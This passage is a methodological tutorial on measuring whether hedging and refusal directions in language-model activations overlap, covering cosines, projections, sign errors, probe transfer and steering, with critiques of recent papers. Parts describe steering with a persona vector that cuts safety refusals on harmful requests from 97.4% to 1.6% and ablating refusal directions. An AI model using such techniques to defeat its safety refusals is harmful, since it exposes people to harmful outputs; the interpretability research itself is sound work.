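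Centring activations subtracts their average, which is often far from zero. This doesn't change a difference-in-means direction, because the average cancels, but it does affect the cosine between a single activation and a direction. Some researchers instead centre a collection of concept directions by subtracting the average direction. This is risky with few concepts. With only r and h, subtracting the average leaves (r − h)/2 and (h − r)/2, whose cosine is −1 regardless of the data. With five directions of equal length after centring, the cosines between pairs average −0.25, so a small negative cosine between hedging and refusal could come entirely from the centring.

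Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. With covariance Σ, the cosine becomes:

cos = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

If the two coordinates in the opening example are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1, whitening divides the first by 3 and reduces the cosine from 0.8 to 0. With standard deviations of 6 and 1, the result is −0.6. The whitened cosine does not change under any invertible change of coordinates, as long as the researcher recomputes Σ, but it does depend on the text used to estimate Σ. If that text contains many refused and hedged answers, those behaviours produce much of the variance, and whitening shrinks the axis under study. Whitening also enlarges directions that barely vary, where estimates are mostly noise.

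Removing dominant components goes further by deleting everything along the first few principal components. In the example, deleting the first coordinate leaves 1 for refusal and −1 for hedging, so the cosine is −1. The same two directions can therefore look closely aligned, perpendicular or exactly opposite, depending on the preprocessing.

Which result to believe depends on what the first coordinate represents. Deleting it is sensible if it tracks prompt length. But if it tracks the model's tendency to avoid committing to an answer, it may be what hedging and refusal have in common, and deleting it leaves only their differences. We can't tell these cases apart from high variance alone. It helps to estimate the components on unrelated text, report how much of each direction's squared length is removed, and check whether the removed part can still be used to tell the behaviours apart.

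### Impossible questions and safety refusal

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports a case in which the choice of space changes the result. Du and Hu studied questions that have no valid answer under formal rules, such as the cotangent of −540° or the result of a Python expression that raises an error. Models often answer these anyway. Du and Hu asked whether the models fail to recognise the problem or recognise it without acting on it. They also asked whether recognition uses the same direction as safety refusal.

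They built 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of coding questions. Each pair contains an answerable question and an impossible one that involve the same operation, and prompt length doesn't distinguish the two. They tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on both subjects, for 22 combinations of model and dataset.

To find the impossibility direction, they computed the top 100 principal components of the activations for half of the answerable questions and removed these components from all the activations. They then subtracted the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for impossible ones. On held-out questions, this direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.939. The safety refusal direction was the usual difference in means, computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. It passed a behavioural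 check in 20 of the 22 combinations.

With no components deleted, the cosine between the impossibility and refusal directions averaged 0.240 and ranged from 0.057 to 0.781. With the 100 components deleted from the impossibility direction, it averaged 0.087 and ranged from 0.020 to 0.130. The second average may be too low, because the refusal direction still included the deleted components, which add to its length and so lower the cosine. When Du and Hu deleted them from both directions as a control, the average rose only to 0.097.

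The deleted components accounted for 81% of the full-space cosine on average. Du and Hu attribute this part to topic, format and sentence structure, which also vary among the answerable questions. That is plausible, but the deleted components evidently also contain information about impossibility, because they alone separated answerable from impossible questions nearly as well as the full activations did (AUROC 0.890 versus 0.907). Du and Hu also trained a linear classifier with a weight for every coordinate in four combinations. In three of them, it did at least as well on the full activations as on the projected ones.

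The projected direction can also be a small remnant of the original. The published figures imply that it has about 19% of the squared length of the full impossibility direction for Mistral-7B on mathematics, and only about 2% for Gemma-3-4B on code, where the full-space cosine was 0.781. So the 0.087 average shows that what remains after the projection barely overlaps with refusal, while the 0.240 average describes the overlap for the whole difference between impossible and answerable questions. Neither average is close to 1, so for most models, recognising impossibility and refusing harmful requests don't share an axis in either space, although the size of their partial overlap differs between the two.

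Du and Hu also considered whether the cosine was low because harmful requests differ from mathematics questions, rather than because the behaviours differ. For four models, they took 50 impossible questions per dataset and contrasted those where the model acknowledged the problem with those where it answered anyway. In the six combinations of model and dataset with more carefully checked labels, the resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. The 0.40 may be too low, since each set had only 15 to 34 examples and noise pulls cosines towards zero. None of the 50 responses in any combination was an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer", so they couldn't build a direction for explicit refusal.

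These results include a change of sign. The table compares cosines for Gemma-3-4B before and after the projection:

| Gemma-3-4B | Full space | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: impossibility and acknowledging it | −0.23 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: acknowledging it and safety refusal | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Code: impossibility and acknowledging it | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Code: acknowledging it and safety refusal | 0.78 | 0.09 |

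On mathematics, the directions for recognising an impossible question and acknowledging it have a somewhat negative cosine in the full space and a positive one in the projected space. The full-space interval runs from −0.50 to 0.60, so the sign of that cosine is uncertain. The change in the last row is harder to dismiss, because the full-space interval there runs from 0.63 to 0.79 and the projection removes almost all of the overlap.

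Two further checks support the low overlap in the projected space. In four combinations, Du and Hu replaced the single impossibility direction with a 10-dimensional subspace, which captured less than 4% of the refusal direction's squared length. They also compared six instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The cosine differed by 0.037 on average, so the low overlap was mostly present before instruction tuning.

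Steering shows that the projected direction is more than leftover noise. Du and Hu added it while the models processed answerable questions and subtracted it on impossible ones. In Mistral-7B, adding it made the model treat answerable questions as invalid, by 33 percentage points more than a random direction did on mathematics and 35 points more on code. Subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions whose flaw it had previously acknowledged, by 38 points more than a random direction did on mathematics and 44 points more on code. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B showed similar effects on code. On mathematics, none of the other three models responded strongly to both adding and subtracting the direction, and strong steering often made their output nonsensical. Explicit refusals hardly increased in any model. Du and Hu didn't steer with the deleted part of the direction, so the experiment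 can't show that this part was irrelevant.

The steering results also depend on imperfect labels. A language model helped label the outputs under a written rubric, and the first author reviewed only uncertain cases. For Mistral-7B on code, a second pass overturned 10 of 37 apparent changes in behaviour, although the largest effect stayed at 35 points. Replacing an earlier keyword-based detector with the rubric reduced 17 of the 24 effects. The labels also affect the cosines for the behaviour-defined direction, but not those between impossibility and safety refusal.

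Using this projection to compare hedging and refusal would delete the main components of variation among plainly answered questions. Those questions differ in difficulty, and probably in the model's confidence in its answers, even when it doesn't hedge. One of the 100 deleted components could therefore represent uncertainty. A researcher could test this by steering with the deleted part of the hedging direction and checking whether the answers become more hedged.

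## Reading projections and their signs

Besides computing a cosine, researchers often plot where a model's answers fall along a direction. To compare hedging with refusal, a researcher projects hedged answers and their plain controls onto the refusal direction and sees which set scores higher. This plot and the cosine are the same measurement, so lower scores for the hedged answers can't confirm a negative cosine. They also don't prove that hedging is the opposite of refusing, because a negative score can mean several other things.

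### The projection repeats the cosine

Let H be the mean activation for the hedged answers and D the mean for their controls, so that the hedging direction is h = H − D. Let r be the refusal direction and u the same direction scaled to length 1. The mean of a set's projections equals the projection of its mean, so the difference between the two average scores is:

shift = H · u − D · u = (H − D) · u = ‖h‖ × cos(h, r)

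The average shift from controls to hedged answers along the refusal direction is the length of the hedging difference times the cosine already computed. If the cosine is negative, the hedged answers score lower on average than their controls, so this projection adds nothing to the cosine. Projecting refused and answered requests onto the hedging direction adds nothing either, because that shift is the length of the refusal difference, ‖r‖, times the same cosine.

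The plot can still look much more impressive than the cosine. Suppose that h has length 20, that its cosine with r is −0.10, and that the scores within each set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

shift = 20 × (−0.10) = −2

The difference between two random scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. The chance that a random control scores above a random hedged answer is therefore:

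AUROC = Φ(2 / 1.41) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. So the refusal direction, with its sign reversed, detects hedging quite well, although the two directions share only (−0.10)², or 1%, of their squared length.

These results are consistent because the AUROC compares the shift with the spread of the scores, while the cosine compares it with the length of h. If the standard deviation along u were 10 instead of 1, the AUROC would drop to 0.56 and the cosine would still be −0.10. Collecting more answers makes the shift more statistically significant but does not enlarge the part the two directions share.

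Projections provide new evidence when the researcher uses new answers. Hedged and unhedged answers on other topics have their own difference vector, and its shift along u shows whether the original cosine also holds for those topics.

The order of the scores within a set also matters, because the average doesn't determine it. Suppose plain answers average 4 on the refusal direction, mildly hedged answers 1 and strongly hedged answers 3. With equal numbers of mild and strong hedges, the hedged set averages 2, so the shift is −2. If hedging and refusal were opposite ends of one scale, the strongest hedges should have the lowest refusal scores, but here they score higher than the mild ones. A researcher can check the order by scoring each hedged answer for decisiveness and correlating those scores with the projections.

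### Where the zero point is

The shift between two sets doesn't depend on the origin, because moving the origin changes both averages by the same amount. The sign of a single average does depend on it. Suppose that direct answers average 4 along the refusal direction, hedged answers 6 and refusals 12, all measured from the zero point of the activation space. The table shows the same three averages from other origins:

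| Origin | Direct | Hedged | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero point of the space | +4 | +6 | +12 |
| Midpoint between direct answers and refusals (8) | −4 | −2 | +4 |
| Average of a sample with 80% direct answers, 10% hedged answers and 10% refusals (5) | −1 | +1 | +7 |
| Average of the direct answers (4) | 0 | +2 | +8 |

Hedged answers are 2 units closer to refusal than direct answers are, a quarter of the way from direct answers to refusals. With the origin at the midpoint, 8, they score −2 because they resemble direct answers more than refusals. The midpoint is a sensible threshold for a classifier, but the negative score doesn't mean that hedging opposes refusal. To show which way hedging moves an answer, the origin has to be the average of the controls.

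Researchers often centre activations on the average of their sample. In the third row, hedging scores +1 because most of the sample consists of direct answers. With equal numbers of all three kinds of answer, the average would be 7.3 and hedging would score −1.3. Adding refusals to the dataset would therefore reverse the sign of hedging's score without changing any of the hedged answers.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) looks at questions that small models can't answer. It compares the activations just before a model answers that it doesn't know with those just before it makes something up. (The paper's "refusals" are what this comparison calls epistemic abstentions.) In Qwen3-1.7B, the activations before an abstention had an average cosine of +0.36 with the abstention direction, and those before a wrong answer averaged +0.10. The wrong answers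 scored above zero, even though they were the negative set when Kazei trained the direction, because the zero point of the space is further from the abstentions than they are. Their positive score therefore doesn't mean that wrong answers are slightly like abstentions.

Comparing activations with each other raises the same issue. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and images in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. In one of these models, UniAR, two random activations had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same medium, and about 0.65 if one came from text and the other from an image. The activations share a large common component, so nearly any two look similar. Zeng and colleagues scaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted their overall mean before comparing them.

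### Other reasons for a wrong sign

A wrong origin is one of several mistakes that can reverse a sign. The table gives a check for each.

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The labels are in the wrong order | Project a few clear examples and confirm that each behaviour scores above its own controls on its own direction |
| A principal component has an arbitrary sign | Orient it with labelled examples before taking the cosine |
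| The origin is not the control average | Report the shift from matched controls |
| A small cosine changes sign across layers | Plot the signed cosine at every layer, together with its null baseline |
| A third variable affects both directions | Estimate a direction for that variable and recompute the cosine without it |

The choice of negative set and the scaling of the coordinates can also reverse a sign without any mistake in the labels.

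The name of a direction often doesn't show which label was subtracted from which, so its sign is easy to misread. Ji and colleagues built their direction from uncertain minus certain answers. A researcher who used the decisiveness scores of Yona and colleagues might subtract in the other order, which would flip the sign of the cosine with refusal. Directions named "confidence", "helpfulness" or "compliance" point away from hedging or refusal, while those named "caution" or "uncertainty" point towards them. It is safest to write the subtraction next to the cosine, for example "hedged minus plain against refused minus answered: −0.10".

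*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* contains a good example of a cosine that changes sign across layers. It compares the refusal direction with an "assistant axis", which contrasts the model's default assistant manner with role-play. The paper describes the cosine as stable across layers. This is true in Llama-3.1-8B, where every listed value from layer 5 onwards is between −0.05 and −0.14. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the sign changes four times over the 14 listed layers. The cosine is +0.08 at layer 12, −0.09 at layer 26 and close to zero at several layers in between.

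In the Qwen model, refusal leans slightly towards the assistant axis at layer 14 and away from it at layer 24. At layer 20, where the researchers steer the model, the cosine is −0.06, while cosines with a random direction reach 0.03 in absolute value. The two directions therefore seem close to unrelated in Qwen, and the sign seems to have no stable meaning.

Third variables are harder to deal with. Hedging and refusal both seem tentative, but their wording can differ sharply in assertiveness. For example, "I can't help with that" has no softening word such as "perhaps". Kazei found that abstentions, too, were fluent, assertive statements of ignorance, and that the model gave each word high probability. A negative cosine between hedging and refusal could therefore come from hedging's softer wording.

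Suppose that a direction for assertive wording has a cosine of 0.4 with refusal and −0.5 with hedging. Its contribution to the cosine between them is:

0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.20

If the total cosine is −0.10, everything else must contribute +0.10. Removing the assertiveness component from both directions and rescaling them gives:

0.10 / √((1 − 0.4²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.13

The sign has changed from negative to positive. Both values are legitimate, but they measure different things. Soft wording is a large part of hedging, so removing it leaves a direction for something like inner doubt, which may not be what the researcher wanted to study. The case for removing length is clearer, because few people would consider it part of either concept. If refusals are short and hedged answers are long, length also pushes the cosine below zero.

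### Opposite or only absent

A low score on a refusal direction might reflect the opposite of refusal, such as eagerness to comply, or it might mean only that nothing has prompted the model to refuse. Some quantities, such as rainfall, can be zero but have no opposite. Subtracting one mean from another always produces a vector with two ends, so we can't tell from the subtraction whether refusal has an opposite.

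Kazei examined both ends of the abstention direction in Qwen3-1.7B. The model was given 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and abstained on 147. It abstained only on questions about events after its training cutoff. The direction came from a probe trained to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model would abstain or answer incorrectly. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations, so "confabulation" would be the natural label for the negative end of the direction.

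To find out what the two ends of the direction correspond to, Kazei passed it through the model's output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", which is how the model's typical abstention begins ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). The lowest-scoring tokens were rare fragments with no common theme, which Kazei explains by saying that a made-up answer can start with almost any name. Some tokens have to come last in any ranking, so only a theme would have suggested a real opposite. The method only covers the next token, so an opposite that affected the rest of the answer wouldn't appear in the list.

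A sparse autoencoder gave a similar result. Among its 32,768 vectors, Kazei found several that responded mainly to abstentions, including ones for hedges, apologies and official-sounding language. None responded mainly to confabulations. The vectors that best separated wrong answers from abstentions also responded to correct answers. This is weaker evidence, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variance in these activations, and its training data came from the base version of the model.

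Steering provides the most direct evidence. Kazei added or subtracted the direction once, at the last token of the prompt, then let the model continue without further steering. The table shows the results of subtracting it, with 30 questions in each group. Steering strength is relative to the average length of an activation vector.

| Original response and outcome | No push | −0.3 | −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
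| Abstained, still abstains | 100% | 40% | 17% |
| Abstained, now gives a wrong answer | 0% | 53% | 77% |
| Correct, still correct | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The results fit a direction that runs from abstaining to attempting an answer, where success depends on whether the model has learned the answer. Most abstentions turned into wrong answers because the model hadn't learned the right ones. If the negative end stood for confabulation, the push should also have turned correct answers into made-up ones, but it almost never did.

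The size of the pushes supports this interpretation. Activations at this point have an average length of about 1,640, so the cosines of +0.36 and +0.10 correspond to projections of about 590 for abstentions and 164 for wrong answers. The weaker push subtracts 500, which takes the average abstention to about 90, close to where wrong answers already are. This removes what distinguished abstentions without moving them towards any opposite.

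The stronger push takes them to about −1,400, far beyond any ordinary answer. If the direction had a real opposite, it should appear at this strength, and the result is more wrong answers. But one of three random directions also turned 16 of 30 abstentions into wrong answers at this strength, so some of the extra effect may come from the size of the push. At the weaker strength, the random directions left at least 29 of the 30 abstentions in place.

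Kazei also shows why it is worth steering with both signs. A direction trained to separate correct from incorrect answers should improve answers with one sign and worsen them with the other. At the largest strengths, 17% of wrong answers became correct with either sign, and between 17% and 20% of correct answers stopped being correct. Strong steering with either sign disturbed answers that were already close to changing. Someone who had tried only the positive sign might have wrongly reported that the direction makes a model more accurate.

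All of this concerns abstention in one small model, and Kazei didn't test whether the abstention direction overlaps with safety refusal. The negative set for safety refusal usually consists of harmless requests that the model answers normally. So we should expect the negative end of a safety-refusal direction to mean an absence of refusal unless someone shows otherwise.

### What the negative set can reveal

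Whether a direction has a real opposite also depends on whether the data include one. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much information examples of one pole contain about the other. They recorded activations for 100 pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment and found the ten main directions for the positive sentences, the negative sentences, and both together. They then measured how much of the difference between the positive and negative mean activations lay within each set of ten directions.

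In two Gemma models, the ten directions from the pooled sentences captured at least 95% of the difference's squared length, while those from either pole alone captured only about 10%. The pattern was weaker in a Qwen model and for political leaning. So we can infer little about where negative sentiment lies from examples of positive sentiment alone. Similarly, if a hedging dataset contains only hedged and plain answers, we can't use it to locate emphatic answers, and we have no grounds for calling the negative end of the direction "certainty".

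The 95% figure doesn't prove that the two poles are opposites. Pooling any two clearly different sets, such as recipes and contracts, would make the difference between them one of the main directions in the data. Showing that two poles lie on either side of a midpoint requires a neutral set.

Suppose that neutral sentences have their mean at (0, 0), positive ones at (3, 4) and negative ones at (−3, 4). The first coordinate represents sentiment and the second emotional intensity:

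positive − negative = (6, 0)

cos(positive − neutral, negative − neutral) = (−9 + 16) / (5 × 5) = 0.28

Positive and negative sentences lie at +3 and −3 along the direction that runs from negative to positive. But the direction from neutral to positive sentences and the direction from neutral to negative sentences have a cosine above zero, because both kinds of sentence are emotional. The same data can therefore make the two kinds look opposite or somewhat similar, depending on what the researcher subtracts.

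For their difference-in-means baseline, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues averaged both poles and subtracted the mean of random sentences, because they wanted a direction towards sentiment in general. In the example above, that gives (0, 4), which has no component along the sentiment coordinate. They call the more usual pole-minus-pole vector "unipolar" because adding it favours one pole, although computing it takes examples of both. Since such names can be confusing, the formula is a better guide to what a vector represents.

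Their preferred tool, the conceptor, is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations is strong and shrinks the rest. A conceptor built from both poles of a concept treats them alike, so it has no sign to interpret. When they applied a conceptor for political leaning to Gemma-2-2B, the average probability of left-leaning options in a multiple-choice test rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The model already favoured those options, so the conceptor probably strengthened an existing tendency. Such methods can help locate the space in which hedging varies, but they can't establish whether refusal lies towards the hedged end or the plain end.

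To test for an opposite of hedging, a researcher can add a set of emphatic answers, such as "It opened in 1932, without any doubt", and compute:

cos(hedged − plain, emphatic − plain)

A value near −1 would mean that plain answers lie between hedged and emphatic ones, and that the direction has a real opposite. A value near +1 would mean that hedged and emphatic answers differ from plain ones in the same way, perhaps because both comment on how certain the answer is. Both differences use plain answers as the negative set, which pushes the cosine towards +0.5, so a value close to −1 would be especially convincing evidence of an opposite.

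The researcher can then place refusals on the same scale. Suppose hedged answers average +10 along the hedging direction and emphatic answers average −6, with each group measured relative to its own controls. If refusals averaged −1, they would mostly lack hedging. If they averaged −5, they would resemble emphatic answers, and the researcher would have reason to say that refusal lies towards the opposite pole from hedging.

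### Similar directions with distant poles

The cosine compares two changes in activations, one from a control set to hedged answers and the other from a control set to refusals. These changes can be parallel even when they happen in different parts of the space, so a positive cosine does not imply that hedged answers and refusals have similar activations.

Zeng and colleagues found that two concept directions can be roughly similar even when the activations used to compute them are far apart. They computed a happy-minus-sad direction from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images. In the middle layers of UniAR, the two directions had a cosine of 0.47, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Images and sentences still occupied separate regions, and the average happy image was more than ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad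 image.

The same pattern appears in a small example with happy and sad images at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and happy and sad sentences at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Happy minus sad is (0, 2) for both images and sentences, so the cosine between the two differences is 1. Yet the happy image is closer to the sad image (2 units) than to the happy sentence (10 units).

Hedged answers usually follow factual questions and refusals usually follow harmful requests, so their activations may well occupy separate regions of the model's activation space. A high cosine between the two directions would then mean that moving from a plain answer to a hedged one resembles moving from compliance to refusal. The distance between hedged answers and refusals would mostly reflect their different subjects, so it is better to compare each set with its own controls than to compare the two sets directly.

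The cross-modal vectors also worked in the other medium. Text vectors made UniAR's images happier or sadder, and image vectors did the same for its text, with most of the effect of vectors from the same medium. Larger cosines tended to go with better transfer, but the correlation across the three models in the study was only 0.38. In one of them, Emu3.5, the two vectors for nearly every concept had a cosine close to zero, and text vectors still steered images about as well as image vectors did. The image vectors were weak in that model, however, which makes them easy to match. Two vectors can therefore have a shared effect even when their cosine is near zero, and a shared sign doesn't guarantee one.

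### Testing a published negative sign

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen between the compliant persona and refusal directions. These are a good test case because the researchers also intervened on both directions. The main text calls the directions "approximately orthogonal", while an appendix interprets the cosines as opposition to refusal. Both descriptions are fair, but they suggest different accounts of the model.

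The sign at least seems reliable, because it is negative at every layer that the paper lists for both models.

We would also expect this sign from the labels. To build the persona direction, the researchers gave each model two sets of system instructions. The positive instructions were to answer completely and directly, and one described hedging as a failure of helpfulness. The negative instructions were to refuse, withhold details, deflect, and bury answers in caveats and hedges. The persona direction is therefore compliant minus evasive. Swapping the labels would make it an evasiveness direction, with cosines of +0.18 and +0.28 with refusal.

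The cosines are surprisingly small given those instructions. One likely reason is that the refusal direction came from subtracting harmless from harmful requests under an ordinary system prompt, so it also contains the harmfulness of the request, whereas the evasive model was reacting to an instruction. The evasive set also mixes refusals with hedged answers, so the cosines don't measure how either behaviour alone relates to the refusal direction.

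The researchers then added the persona vector at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. These drops are expected with a negative cosine, because adding the persona vector lowers the projection on the refusal direction.

Cosines this far from −1 don't rule out direct cancellation as the explanation, though the researchers argue that they do. By the projection identity, a long push that points only partly against the refusal direction can lower the refusal projection as much as a shorter push directly against it. The push here was three times the length of a reference vector, so it lowered the projection by 3 × 0.18, or 0.54, reference lengths in Llama and by 0.84 in Qwen. Whether that is enough to cancel refusal depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along the refusal direction,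 which the paper doesn't report.

A drop in refusals isn't the same as a rise in compliance, either. In Llama, only 42% of the steered responses counted as harmful answers. Another 56% were neither harmful nor recognisable as refusals, and most of these were probably incoherent or off topic. The researchers detected refusals with a list of stock phrases, so a refusal in unusual wording would also have ended up in this group. The steered model's answers to 50 harmless questions were all coherent, which suggests that steering didn't make the model incoherent in general. But no condition added a random vector of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drop in refusals was specific to the persona.

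The next experiment removed the persona component after adding it. Removing it at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8% in Llama and 67.1% in Qwen, almost exactly where they had started. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that the persona controls refusal. But they removed the component at the same layer where they had just added it. If v is the persona direction scaled to length 1 and a is the size of the push, the removal gives:

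(x + a×v) − ((x + a×v) · v)×v = x − (x · v)×v

The push cancels completely, whatever its size. This leaves the original activation without its persona component, so the condition ablates the persona with no steering.

Seen that way, the result is useful for a different reason. If the persona and refusal were opposite ends of one axis, removing the persona component should have removed the refusal signal at that layer too. Refusals hardly changed. The geometry predicts this, since at cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 the persona accounts for only 3% and 8% of the refusal direction's squared length. (Later layers could also write some of the signal back, so an ablation at every layer would be a harder test.)

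Removing the persona component at layer 22 is a fairer test of whether the push works through the persona direction, because two layers have processed the push by then. Refusals recovered to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6% and 32.3%. Most of the effect therefore still depended on the persona direction at layer 22. Removing it at layer 24 restored far fewer refusals. Removing it at layer 18 had no such effect because the push came later, at layer 20.

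Adding the refusal direction at layer 22, on top of the persona push, raised refusals from 1.6% to 42.8% in Llama and from 31.9% to 69.6% in Qwen. These increases are consistent with both partial cancellation and the researchers' view that the persona acts late, after the model has classified the request as one to refuse. Their main evidence for timing is that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't help. The layer-14 responses are puzzling, though, because in Llama a safety classifier flagged 98% of them as unsafe, while a second judge found almost no harmful information in them, even less than in the unsteered model's responses.

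The researchers never tested subtracting the persona vector. If the negative cosine reflects a real opposition, subtracting the vector should make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting less of it might only make their answers more hedged. This experiment would show whether the evasive end of the direction produces hedging, refusal or both, which the cosines alone can't determine.

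## Testing the claim with steering, removal and classifier transfer

Cosine similarity compares two vectors but doesn't show how the model uses them. To test whether hedging and refusal share an axis, a researcher has to use each direction to classify new examples, add it to the model's activations, and remove it from them. Classifier transfer comes first because it needs only stored activations.

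### Classifier transfer in both directions

The researcher trains one probe to separate hedged answers from their plain controls, then uses it unchanged to score refused and answered requests. The researcher also trains a probe on refusals and uses it to score the hedged and plain answers. AUROC suits this test because it needs no threshold. A threshold that works for hedging will rarely work for refusals from a different part of the activation space.

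| Hedging probe on refusals | Refusal probe on hedged answers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | A shared signal with the same sign |
| Well below 0.5 | Well below 0.5 | A shared signal with opposite signs |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No shared signal that these probes detect |
| Far from 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A shared signal that is much weaker in the hedged answers |

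An AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as one of 0.9, since the probe then ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse.

Testing transfer in only one direction can mislead, because the same cosine can produce near-perfect transfer one way and weak transfer the other. Suppose the hedging and refusal difference vectors have a cosine of 0.3, the refusal vector has length 30 and the hedging vector length 5, and scores within each set are normal with a standard deviation of 3. Along the hedging direction, refused requests score 30 × 0.3 = 9 above answered ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. Along the refusal direction, hedged answers score only 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 above plain ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.64.

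Each probe's AUROC on new examples of its own behaviour gives a ceiling for the transfer AUROCs, and the matched-format control gives a floor. If the hedging probe does as well on that control as on refusals, it is probably detecting the form of the reply. Even clean transfer in both directions shows only that the probes share a signal, not that their directions lie on the same axis. Probes for rhetorical questions, for example, worked across datasets with cosines of only 0.2 to 0.4 between their directions.

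### Steering with both signs and several strengths

In the steering test, the researcher adds and subtracts each direction separately, counting hedges and refusals each time. If the two directions lie on the same axis and point the same way, adding either one raises both counts and subtracting either one lowers both. If they point opposite ways, each change raises one count and lowers the other. If adding and subtracting the hedging direction both raise refusals, the steering is probably disrupting the model instead of moving it along an axis.

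The prompts have to leave room for hedging and refusal to increase or decrease, so the test needs questions that the model hedges on about half the time and requests near its refusal boundary. Each direction also has to affect its own behaviour. If the hedging direction can't produce hedging, its failure to affect refusals is only weak evidence that the two directions lie on different axes.

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing effects. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a simple rule for steering with strength m, assuming that concepts are linear, nearly perpendicular directions:

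log-odds after steering = log-odds before + a × m

Here a is a constant for the concept, and the log-odds of a behaviour with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a behaviour from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. Equal changes in log-odds can therefore look very different in percentages if one starts near 100%.

A sharper test of whether the directions are interchangeable is to compare the ratios of their effects in log-odds. Suppose that adding the hedging direction raises the log-odds of hedging by 2 and of refusing by 1. If the refusal direction lies on the same axis, its effects should have the same 2:1 ratio, such as 4 and 2. Effects of 0.5 on hedging and 3 on refusing would mean that the two directions do different things, even though each makes both behaviours more likely.

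The strength can also decide the sign of a cross-effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of each token changes with strength in a model where the push acts directly on the output scores:

rate of change = probability × (the token's boost − the average boost)

The boost is the amount that each unit of strength adds to a token's log-score, and the average boost weights every token by its current probability. As the strength increases, the most boosted tokens gain probability, which raises the average. A token with a moderate boost therefore becomes more likely at first, while its boost is above the average, and less likely once the average exceeds it.

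The same formula can be applied to whole responses as a rough illustration. Suppose that a model gives plain answers 90% of the time, hedges 9% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and that adding the refusal direction has boosts of 0, 1 and 3 respectively:

| Strength | Plain | Hedged | Refused | Hedged share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 21% |
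| 2 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 42% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 97% | 67% |

A researcher who tried only strength 1 would report that the refusal direction doubles hedging. At strength 3, the same direction seems to suppress it. The last column resolves the conflict, because among the responses that still contain an answer, hedging rises throughout. (In a real experiment, those remaining answers may come from easier or safer prompts, so the researcher should compare results on the same prompts.)

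### Controls and scoring

Any large intervention can change a model's behaviour, so every condition needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. In Kazei's abstention experiment, one of three random directions turned more than half of the abstentions into wrong answers at the highest strength. Each comparison should therefore use enough random directions to give a range of effects, and the real direction's cross-effect should fall outside that range.

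Output quality needs its own score because incoherent text contains neither a hedge nor a refusal and can make a behaviour seem to have disappeared. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) count a response as a success only if the behaviour changed as intended and the text is still coherent.

Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases is unreliable. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human labels for 50 responses from a reasoning model. A list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" found 36% of the refusals, while a trained safety classifier found 84%. The list correctly labelled all the responses that complied, and the classifier correctly labelled 88% of them. With a detection rate of 36%, a true refusal rate of 80% would be measured as 29%. If steering changes the wording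 of refusals, the detection rate can differ between conditions, so the measured refusal rate can change even when the true rate stays the same.

A yes-or-no label for refusal does not separate safety refusal from epistemic abstention, the distinction that matters most here. Joad and colleagues found that steering with their directions produced similar refusal rates but different kinds of reply. The direction for incomplete requests led to terse statements of confusion, the directions for unanswerable and unsupported requests led to replies stressing that the task was impossible, and the directions from safety data led to replies about harm or illegality. Many of the replies in the first two groups are closer to abstention than to safety refusal, but the classifier counted them as refusals. A comparison with hedging needs at least five labels: plain answer, hedged answer, abstention, refusal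 and unusable text.

Steering can add a behaviour to some responses and remove it from others, so both counts matter as well as the net change. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, one push made 22% of responses start to show the target behaviour and 16% stop showing it. The net gain of 6 percentage points correctly summarises the average effect, but it doesn't show that the behaviour changed in 38% of responses.

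### Removing one direction and measuring the other

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The researcher removes the refusal direction and counts hedged answers to factual questions, then removes the hedging direction instead and counts refusals of borderline requests. If both behaviours depend on the same axis, removing either direction should affect both.

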